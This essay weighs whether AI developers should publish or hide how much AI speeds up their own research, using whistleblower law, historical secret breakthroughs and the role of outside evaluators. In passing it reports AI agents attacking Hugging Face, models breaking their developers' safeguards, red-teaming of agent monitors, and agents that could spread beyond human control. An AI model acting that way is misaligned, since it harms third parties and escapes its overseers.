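The number of people who know a secret matters because any of them could leak it. As an illustration, if each person had a 1% chance of revealing the secret within six months, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 people would reveal it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. For 20 people, it would be about 18%. Real employees influence one another, so the chance could be lower than this in a loyal team or higher in an angry one.

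Automated research could move a company from the first case towards the second. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers that never go home or meet reporters, and can't keep documents the company wants deleted. An equally secure project staffed by humans would need guards, interrogations and staff who lived on site, which few good researchers would tolerate. The company could also move junior staff to unrelated projects, divide the remaining work so that few people saw all of it, and have AI monitor employees' computers for signs of a leak.

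AI workers can't yet be relied on to keep secrets. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents drew far more attention to OpenAI's internal work than an employee talking about it would have. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A company with such gaps in its monitoring can't be sure what its AI workers will do, or that similar monitoring would catch a determined employee.

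### What protects an employee who speaks out

In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that threatened their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements, to set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not to punish staff who went public when those channels failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of AI's dangers involve nothing illegal.

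This gap is especially wide for a research speedup, because a company can generally hide one without breaking the law. Several American laws protect employees in narrower situations.

| Law | What it protects | Why it may not cover a hidden speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Confidential disclosure of a trade secret to an official or lawyer to report a suspected crime or other breach of law | The speedup itself breaks no law |
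| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Reports of possible securities violations to the SEC | The company must have misled investors, not only the public |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Reports of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the act, by staff who handle the most serious safety risks | Most researchers have other jobs, and the act defines catastrophe by deaths or damage, not by loss of democratic control |

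None of the three gives an employee a general right to tell a newspaper. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give broader protection to reports about dangers from AI.

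Anthropic's share sale could make the securities route more useful, because an employee who knew that the company had hidden a much larger speedup from investors might have a violation to report. The speedup would have to be large enough to matter to shareholders, and a carefully worded warning in the filing might defeat the claim.

Even a legally protected whistleblower may not be believed. Companies and enthusiasts have announced breakthroughs so often that a post saying "our AI is doing all the research now" would look like more hype. A company could also hide a true leak by spreading false ones. To be convincing, an insider would probably need records of a model carrying out research by itself, internal papers or a large volume of messages, and taking these carries the greatest legal risk. Employees who think they might one day need to speak out can prepare by deciding what evidence would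 alarm them and which officials or journalists could judge it.

### What staff said in 2026

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him saying that neither company "is acting responsibly" and that both are heading straight for self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe.

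In the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Ball also told Axios that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents but was working on one.

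Three of these four people were still employed when they spoke, and their chief executives soon said similar things, so both companies do have a culture of open warning. That makes complete silence about a runaway research programme less likely. But all four warned about where AI was heading, and their companies were already giving milder versions of the same warning. None of the four disclosed a secret speedup or the evidence for one. An employee who did could lose their job and be sued, and we can learn little from these cases about how a company would respond.

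Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave a reason to be cautious about such warnings. He said technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Such audits would give an outside body a way to learn about a speedup without relying on an employee to speak up.

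Warnings also help only if officials are willing to act on them. On the day Coxon announced his resignation, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. He said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

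## What happened when past breakthroughs were hidden

The arguments about hidden speedups are mostly theoretical, because nobody has yet uncovered a large one years after it began. But governments have hidden other breakthroughs, and historians can now say how those secrets came out and what followed. The six cases below range from a battleship order kept secret for a few months to a cipher kept secret for 27 years.

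### HMS Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought was a British battleship with ten heavy guns of a single size and steam turbines that made it faster than other battleships. It made the others look obsolete, including Britain's own. Rivals knew a ship was coming because the naval budget of 1905 listed one new battleship, but Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, kept the design secret. Ross suggests in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher also wanted to build the ship so fast that rivals would hesitate over their own programmes. Portsmouth dockyard finished it in little more than a year, instead of the usual two.

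Fisher wanted rivals to admire the Dreadnought, so he could hardly hide it. King Edward VII launched the ship in February 1906 in front of the world's press, according to the BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race*. That April Sir William White, a former director of naval construction, argued that foreign experts could not miss such a large ship and already had the information they needed. He thought secrecy mainly left the British public with inaccurate guesses. White opposed Fisher, but the naval correspondent of *The Times*, who supported Fisher, also disliked the secrecy.

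Germany began four ships of the same type in 1907. According to Ross, the historian John Brooks thinks the Dreadnought needlessly encouraged the rivalry. Britain had usually let other navies innovate, then overtaken them with its faster shipyards. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online mentions a common criticism that Fisher threw away Britain's lead in older battleships. Ross replies that Brooks overlooks Fisher's real aim, a fast cruiser with heavy guns, for which the Dreadnought was a logical interim step.

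None of this shows that secrecy caused the Anglo-German naval race. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, notes that Germany built its fleet to challenge British sea power. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the programme, calculated that 60 German battleships would force Britain to build at least 90, more than it could pay for or crew. He was wrong, and by 1914 Britain had 29 battleships and battlecruisers of the new type, while Germany had 17.

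Secrecy did more obvious damage inside the Royal Navy. Fisher worked through committees of officers who agreed with him and explained his ideas to few others. As a result, Ross (2010) argues in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, the navy never properly debated them. When a feud with another admiral distracted Fisher, nobody else could make the case for his fast cruisers. The navy put them in the line of battle, where their thin armour made them vulnerable. Ross accepts that Britain still won the race, but attributes this largely to the limits of German strategy.

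### The naval scare of 1909

The same race produced a closer parallel to a hidden research speedup. German law set a public timetable for new warships, but the British came to fear that Germany was secretly building faster. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that two battleships due for contract after 1 April 1909 already had builders. In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Seligmann uses Admiralty papers to trace what happened next.

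The British naval attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the report. When the German authorities refused to let him visit a shipyard in Danzig, he concluded that they had something to hide. Trevor Dawson, a manager at the arms company Vickers who collected intelligence for the Admiralty, walked out on the ice in front of the yard and saw that work on a large battleship had begun. He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's guns and much of its armour, was buying about as much nickel for six months as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

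The Admiralty concluded that ships begun early would be ready early. It worked out how many battleships and battlecruisers of the new type each side would have by spring 1912.

| Forecast for spring 1912 | Ships |
|---|---|
| Britain | 18 |
| Germany, on its published timetable | 13 |
| Germany, with the suspected acceleration | 17 |
| Germany, in the worst case | 21 |
| Germany, in fact | 10 |

Crowds demanded eight new ships with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government had ordered two the year before, and it eventually ordered eight.

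The Admiralty was right that the contracts had been promised early. Tirpitz admitted this in March 1909 and said he had done it to get a better price. But German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, whereas the head of British naval intelligence had expected little more than two years. British visitors had seen excellent shipyards and gun factories. They had not noticed that armour plate usually arrived late, because one group made almost all of it, or that the German navy's purchasing rules caused long delays. Outsiders could make the same mistake about AI research, since it is easier to see how much code AI writes than what is slowing the rest of the work.

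Tirpitz also lost credibility. He had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, so British officials didn't believe him when he said, truthfully, that these ships would not enter service early. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". If a developer is caught understating its speedup, officials might add a similar margin to its later figures.

Seligmann makes a good case against some historians' suspicion that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get money. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge, had built his career on cutting spending, yet he risked that career to get the extra ships. The navy's internal publications still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913. The officials were probably sincere, but they overestimated the German fleet by at least 70%.

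### The Soviet atomic test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, explains that Moscow wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons programme. People who now want to keep a speedup in AI research quiet to avoid alarming rivals have the same worry.

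Their secret lasted five days. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. The air force had only begun running the system routinely that spring, so a test a year earlier might have escaped notice. On 9 September the CIA's director told President Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. American and British planes collected more samples, and the US Navy found radioactive traces in rainwater. Scientists worked out from the debris that the bomb used plutonium and had exploded between 27 and 30 August.

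Soviet leaders had no idea that the United States could detect their first nuclear test, History News Network reports. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he said that Americans were entitled to know about atomic developments as far as national security allowed. He didn't give the date of the test or explain how the government knew about it, but Soviet spies at the British embassy found out anyway.

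The Soviet bomb surprised Washington partly because American estimates were poor. Friedman and Lockhart write that General Groves and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had once thought the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb. By 1949 the CIA's analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. They repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test and eleven days after their own director's report to Truman. They had also ignored information from the agency's spies, such as details of German factories making a metal that the Soviet Union needed to process uranium.

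American officials then made the opposite mistake. In October air force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951.

The United States reacted to the Soviet test, as Moscow had expected. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Commissioner Lewis Strauss argued for it. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would continue. American physicists had discussed the idea since the war, but the Soviet test gave its supporters a much stronger argument. Burr also counts the test among the causes of NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending.

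It is less clear that a longer secret would have prevented the race, because Soviet physicists had started work on their own hydrogen bomb by 1948. The United States would also have planned for the Korean War believing that only it and its allies could have atomic weapons, the sort of mistake described in theories of hidden power shifts.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had. It tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles by the early 1960s, and American politicians began to talk of a "missile gap". The Soviet Union deployed only a few of its first intercontinental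 missiles because they were so large and slow to fuel.

President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he couldn't cite the photographs without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election, and early in 1961 he ordered faster production of American missiles.

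In September 1961, satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. In October, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly described the strength of American forces to show Moscow that its bluff had failed. The United States kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 missiles of one type alone. The bluff thus helped to leave the Soviet Union further behind, and its wish to catch up was probably one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

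American secrecy about the U-2 also helped the false belief persist. Similarly, a government that learned from spies that a rival's AI research was slow couldn't reassure its public without endangering the source.

### Biological weapons after 1972

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. It then secretly expanded its programme, running much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

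In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, deputy head of Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the programme, left for the United States in 1992 and told American officials much more. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

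This secret lasted about 17 years even though thousands of people knew it. Soviet staff couldn't easily leave the country, leakers faced severe punishment, and most workers knew only their own part. AI developers can also divide up the work, but they can't keep staff from leaving the country and have little power to punish leakers severely.

No arms race followed, because the West knew too little to react while the programme was growing, and the Soviet Union was collapsing by the time the West found out. But the Soviet scientists thought they were in a race. Many assumed President Nixon was lying when he publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969. Alibek wrote that he stopped believing in a secret American programme only after visiting American sites in December 1991. Nixon's announcement had not reassured him, because he couldn't check it. This is evidence for openness with inspection,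 and against expecting much from a developer's unverified promise to slow down.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the separate key that decrypts it.

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a related one soon afterwards. GCHQ kept the work secret and made little use of it, partly because the calculations were too heavy for the computers of the time.

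Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers who knew nothing of this, published the idea in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method essentially the same as Cocks's. Their work became a foundation of secure payments on the internet and brought them prizes, a patent and a company. GCHQ revealed its earlier work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

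GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but its lead over outside researchers was only six years for the idea and four for the practical method. The secrecy didn't start or prevent a race. It mainly hurt the inventors, who got no public credit for decades, and Britain, which gave up the chance to sell the invention. An AI developer that hid a training method could likewise see a competitor publish or patent it. Its lead would probably be shorter than GCHQ's, because several well-funded companies are working on the same problems.

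### Racing, surprise and the life of secrets

| Case | What the owners hid | How long it stayed hidden | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought | The design | About a year | The navy put the ship on show | Germany built the same type |
| Naval scare of 1909 | Early contracts for two ships | A few months | A newspaper, an attaché and a businessman | Britain ordered eight ships |
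| Soviet atomic test | The explosion | 5 days from American intelligence, 25 from the public | Air samples | The United States sped up its weapons programmes |
| Missile gap | A shortage of missiles | About four years | Satellites | A larger American missile force |
| Biological weapons | The whole programme | About 17 years | Defectors | Diplomatic pressure and an admission |
| Public-key cryptography | The method | 27 years, though outsiders found it after six | GCHQ announced it | Others took the credit and the profits |

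In 1909 and during the missile gap, governments reacted strongly to rivals whose progress they knew about but couldn't measure, and they overestimated that progress. Governments reacted much less to secrets they had no hint of. So these cases give some support to the idea that silence keeps rivals calm, but only if the rivals suspect nothing. The leading AI developers can no longer keep rivals calm this way, because they have already announced that AI is speeding up their research. Their rivals are closer to the Admiralty's position in 1909, when it knew about a rival's progress but couldn't measure it.

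The Soviet test is the best evidence against disclosure, because Truman's announcement of it was true and still helped to speed up a race. Better information would have corrected the forecasts of 1909 and 1960, but it couldn't have prevented the American reaction to a real Soviet bomb. By analogy, publishing how much AI is speeding up AI research should calm rivals if the speedup is smaller than they fear, but probably won't if it is large.

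American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb years later than it did. They then overestimated what it could do with the bomb, and later overestimated its missile force. A government that has just been badly surprised may therefore judge the next warning poorly.

How long a secret lasted depended more on whether it left traces a rival could collect than on how many people knew it. Radioactive dust revealed the bomb within days. Biopreparat's laboratories looked like ordinary drug factories, and a mathematical method leaves no physical trace.

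### Secrets that are missing from the list

We know about these cases because the secrets came out, so they lead us to underestimate how long secrets last. Suppose each hidden breakthrough has a 5% chance of coming out each year, so that secrets last 20 years on average. Twenty years after a group of such secrets began, 64% would be public, and those would have lasted about nine years on average. A historian who knew only of those would think that secrets last less than half as long as they do.

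Cases where exposure had dramatic results are probably also overrepresented here, because people write about secrets whose exposure led to a race or a scandal and largely ignore those whose exposure changed nothing. Even without these biases, six cases would be too few to give a reliable rate, and five of the six involve states that were already rivals.

### Where AI differs

Governments kept the secrets in all six cases. They could imprison people who talked, and they didn't depend on customers. AI developers have to attract investors and staff who can leave for a competitor, so their secrets should not last as long. But companies haven't signed arms treaties and don't owe their rivals' governments an explanation, so outsiders may have no right to ask for one. GCHQ could also leave its discovery unused. A developer has strong reasons to use a faster way of doing research at once, and rivals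 can then learn something from the models it releases.

AI advances can be copied much faster than battleships could. Germany had to adapt its shipyards to build ships like the Dreadnought, and its first entered service in 1909, three years after the original. A developer that learns a rival's training method can use it in its next training run, and a thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself. The Dreadnought is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a developer published the cause of its speedup.

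AI progress also produces nothing like the radioactive dust that can be collected after a nuclear explosion. The closest equivalent is a released model, which outsiders can test to estimate how far its developer has come. A developer that keeps its best models for its own staff leaves very little evidence.

Governments also have less time now. In 1909 the British had about three years before the ships they feared could sail, and they eventually saw that they had been wrong. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so an estimate of its research pace could be out of date before a government decided how to respond.

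## The facts the two sides dispute

Some people want developers to publish how much AI speeds up their research, and others want them to keep it secret. Both sides often want a slower, more careful race, but they disagree about the facts. Those who favor secrecy think that secrets last long enough to matter, that a published figure gives away part of the method, and that rivals respond to it by hurrying. Those who favor publishing doubt all three claims and hope that outside evaluators can check what the public can't see.

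### How long secrets last

The value of hiding a method depends on how soon rivals find the same method or one as good. Three well-known advances give a rough idea of how long this takes.

| Advance | What OpenAI published about the method | An early comparable model from a rival | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A detailed paper | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Almost nothing | Google's Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 11 months |
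| o1, September 2024 | Results without the recipe | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Rivals took as long to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had explained, as GPT-4, which it had kept secret. Secrecy may still have delayed them on GPT-4. Few companies wanted a model as large as GPT-3 in 2020, but by 2023 every large technology company was trying to match GPT-4, and some might have done so sooner if OpenAI had explained how it was built. DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, probably because it was already working on a similar idea.

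Epoch AI, which has compared many more models, estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using its capabilities index, it put the lag at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The measures differ, so the fall from a year to three months probably overstates how much the gap closed. All three estimates predate most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

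A developer can also keep a method secret for a long time even if others soon match its scores. A follower can match a score by using more computers or by distillation, without learning the leader's method. The lag is also measured from a model's public release, not from when the developer's staff start using it. Suppose staff use a model for two months before its release, and an open model matches it three months after the release. The follower is then five months behind the leader's internal models. If AI has doubled the leader's pace of research, the leader has made ten months of progress at the old pace in those five months.

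In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported how quickly information leaked from 100 American firms. Rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the result worked within about a year. Processes leaked more slowly than products. A training method is a process that customers never see, which suggests it would stay secret for a year or more.

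AI researchers often change employers, which should shorten the time a developer can keep its methods secret. California's courts generally won't enforce noncompete agreements. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including contributors to o1, and made Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, chief scientist of its new laboratory. The law forbids departing researchers to take documents or use trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed. In Britain, where noncompete agreements can be enforceable, Google DeepMind reportedly kept some departing staff out of rival companies for up to a year, presumably because it expected their knowledge to be worth much less by then.

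Anthropic could provide better evidence by waiting a year and then releasing some of the passages it cut from METR's report. If rivals had published the same methods by then, the cuts would have protected little, and supporters of secrecy would have to lower their estimate of its benefits. If nobody else had found the methods, supporters of openness would have to accept that disclosure in 2026 could have given away a lead of at least a year.

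### What rivals can infer from a number

A developer can safely publish the size of a speedup only if rivals can't use it to work out the cause. Rivals usually lack one of the numbers they would need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found them most secretive about their training data and training compute. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the later edition used new indicators and scored some new companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

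Without the compute figure, a rival that sees a developer's pace double can't tell whether the company spent more or found better methods. METR's public report largely removed that doubt for Anthropic by ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Readers therefore learned something about the cause of the speedup as well as its size, but "better methods and data, mostly thanks to AI" is far too general to show a rival how to reproduce it.

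Rivals can also learn more from a figure that the developer publishes more often. Suppose a rival considers four causes of a speedup equally likely: a new internal model, more computers, new hires and a new source of data. A yearly figure of 2x fits all four equally well, so the rival still gives each a 25% chance. Now suppose the developer publishes monthly figures, and they jump just after staff receive a new model. If the chance of seeing that jump is 80% when the model is the cause and 10% for each other cause, the probability that the model is the cause rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

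The kinds of figure that developers publish, or that researchers have asked for, differ in the same way.

| Figure | What it reveals about the size | What it reveals about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly multiple for model progress | A good deal, within a wide range | Little, unless the rival also knows the growth in compute |
| Monthly multiples | The same, with dates | Which event came just before a jump |
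| Share of code that AI writes | Very little | That AI helps with coding, which every rival knows |
| Staff survey | Little, since people overrate their own gains | Which tasks gained most, if the survey asks |
| Share of computers that serve internal models | Some | Where the developer is placing its bets |
| Pretraining perplexity over time | Part of it | Whether the gain came in pretraining or later |

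The code share and the staff survey are the safest measures to publish, but also the least useful. The internal compute share is more useful, and Charnock and colleagues want developers to report it because it shows how fast they are automating research. But the same paper warns that competitors could learn from such details about a new pretraining run well before release.

Figures that are harmless to publish separately can help rivals when combined. OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity improved over time. If perplexity kept improving at a steady rate while the company's benchmark scores rose faster, a rival could conclude that the speedup came from work done after pretraining and move its own researchers to that work. A company that checks each figure separately before publication would miss this risk.

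METR could test whether the public version of its report reveals what caused the speedup, because it has seen the full text. It could give the public version to engineers who have never worked for Anthropic, ask them to name the causes, and score their answers against what Anthropic removed. If they did no better than engineers who had not read the report, the case for hiding the size of the speedup would be much weaker. If they named the main methods, McCandlish's fear of a roadmap would apply to the numbers as well as to the deleted passages. Anthropic would have to agree to the test, since even a score would disclose something about what it removed.

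### Whether rivals react

In September 2026, OpenAI announced its research intern and Anthropic announced its index. METR published its estimate on 5 November. According to the alarm argument, rivals would then spend more, release sooner or test less.

Nobody can yet see a change in spending. Listed companies explain their investment plans when they publish quarterly results, and the first results for a quarter that includes METR's report are due in early 2027. Even a large increase then would be hard to interpret, because these companies were already raising spending before anyone published a speedup multiple.

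Releases are a little easier to observe. According to thezvi, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, and Google's Gemini Neon was getting very good reviews. Preparing a model takes much longer than three weeks, so METR's report could at most have affected the release dates. At least one release would probably have followed the report anyway. If each of three rivals independently has an even chance of releasing a model in any month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

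The clearest reaction was toward more openness. In September Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and within days OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for them. The companies evidently watch each other's announcements and respond quickly when doing so is easy. But OpenAI was matching a safety promise, which may be easier than ignoring a rival's speedup.

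The pressure in Congress has been to slow AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. They were responding to models that had broken their developers' safeguards, not to a speedup figure. Common Dreams reported that Casar renewed the call on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

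This is weak evidence for either side. It covers only a few weeks, several things happened at once, and nobody knows what rivals would have done without the disclosures. It also provides almost no information about Beijing, although the alarm argument is stronger for governments than for companies.

Internal documents would be much better evidence. If they showed that a rival's managers had cut a safety test or moved computers from customers to research, and had given Anthropic's pace as the reason, supporters of disclosure would have to accept that even a bare multiple can do harm. If they showed that the share of its computing a rival used internally had kept to its earlier trend through several disclosures, the fear of alarm would look exaggerated, at least for companies. A lawsuit might reveal some of this, and so may OpenAI's share offering, expected in 2027, because the company will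 have to describe its spending to investors.

### Whether an evaluator can hold the secret

If a trusted outsider can see everything and publish only conclusions, the public learns the size of the speedup without rivals learning what caused it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's arrangement with METR in roughly these terms. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive.

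Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted much more control over evaluators' reports than Amodei's September promise implied. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

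By mid-October the terms of access had become more favourable to evaluators. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, allow prompt publication of assessments, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its terms, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is more than other evaluators get, though customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stayed off limits.

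| Tier | Access | Who decides what appears |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge in public |
| Third, METR | Similar to an employee's | Largely as in the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can insist on "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. The White House accord that the companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work, so nobody outside Anthropic can reverse a redaction.

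These terms did not govern the November report on Anthropic's pace. McCandlish said work on that report began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The report's rules let Anthropic remove any non-public information. An embedded team writing the same report today could at least contest each cut. Whether it could publish more depends on how narrowly Anthropic defines a redaction when the subject is its training methods. The ban on seeing model architecture might also keep the team from explaining some of the speedup.

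A company's power to end its arrangement with METR matters more than its power to redact. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges adds that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR had already disclosed these ties, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and report the rest. It takes no payment from developers but depends on them for access, which donors can't provide.

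That dependence has already affected what METR wrote. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a visit planned for two days took six, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A company may therefore be able to influence a report without overruling the evaluator.

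METR has a fairly good record of keeping secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to see, and can reach most services only from approved devices. Outside experts advise METR on security, and it runs tests and audits at least once a year. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody gained access to sensitive information in either incident.

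An evaluator that works with more companies holds more of their secrets, which makes it a better target. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence the public report disclosed, but had no editorial control. This is the best existing example of an intermediary holding several rivals' secrets at once. One safeguard under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks, but it would also keep any single team from comparing how fast the developers are moving, which is what a government planning a slowdown would most want to know.

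Another idea is to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, but this conflicts with METR's request for private interviews. A researcher who thinks the company is understating its speedup is unlikely to say so in front of a colleague from the legal department. Observers would also learn how the evaluators test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' information particularly badly. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, which would inflate the scores evaluators use to estimate the speedup.

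Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a law requiring embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Such a law could answer Gyges's main objection if it also stopped developers from choosing and dismissing their evaluators, as they do now. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators also get less access than promised. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that Amodei's wider plan, in which regulators would clear models case by case, would let companies continue dangerous work with "a stamp of approval".

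A leak traced to an evaluator would strengthen the developers' case for tighter control, and so would a theft from METR's systems. To strengthen their own case, supporters of evaluators need METR to publish a finding that hurts Anthropic, dispute a redaction in public, and still have access to the company's offices and systems some months later. The report on Anthropic's pace was a partial test, since it said that the company's public account understated the acceleration, but the embedded team had been at work for only three weeks when the report appeared.
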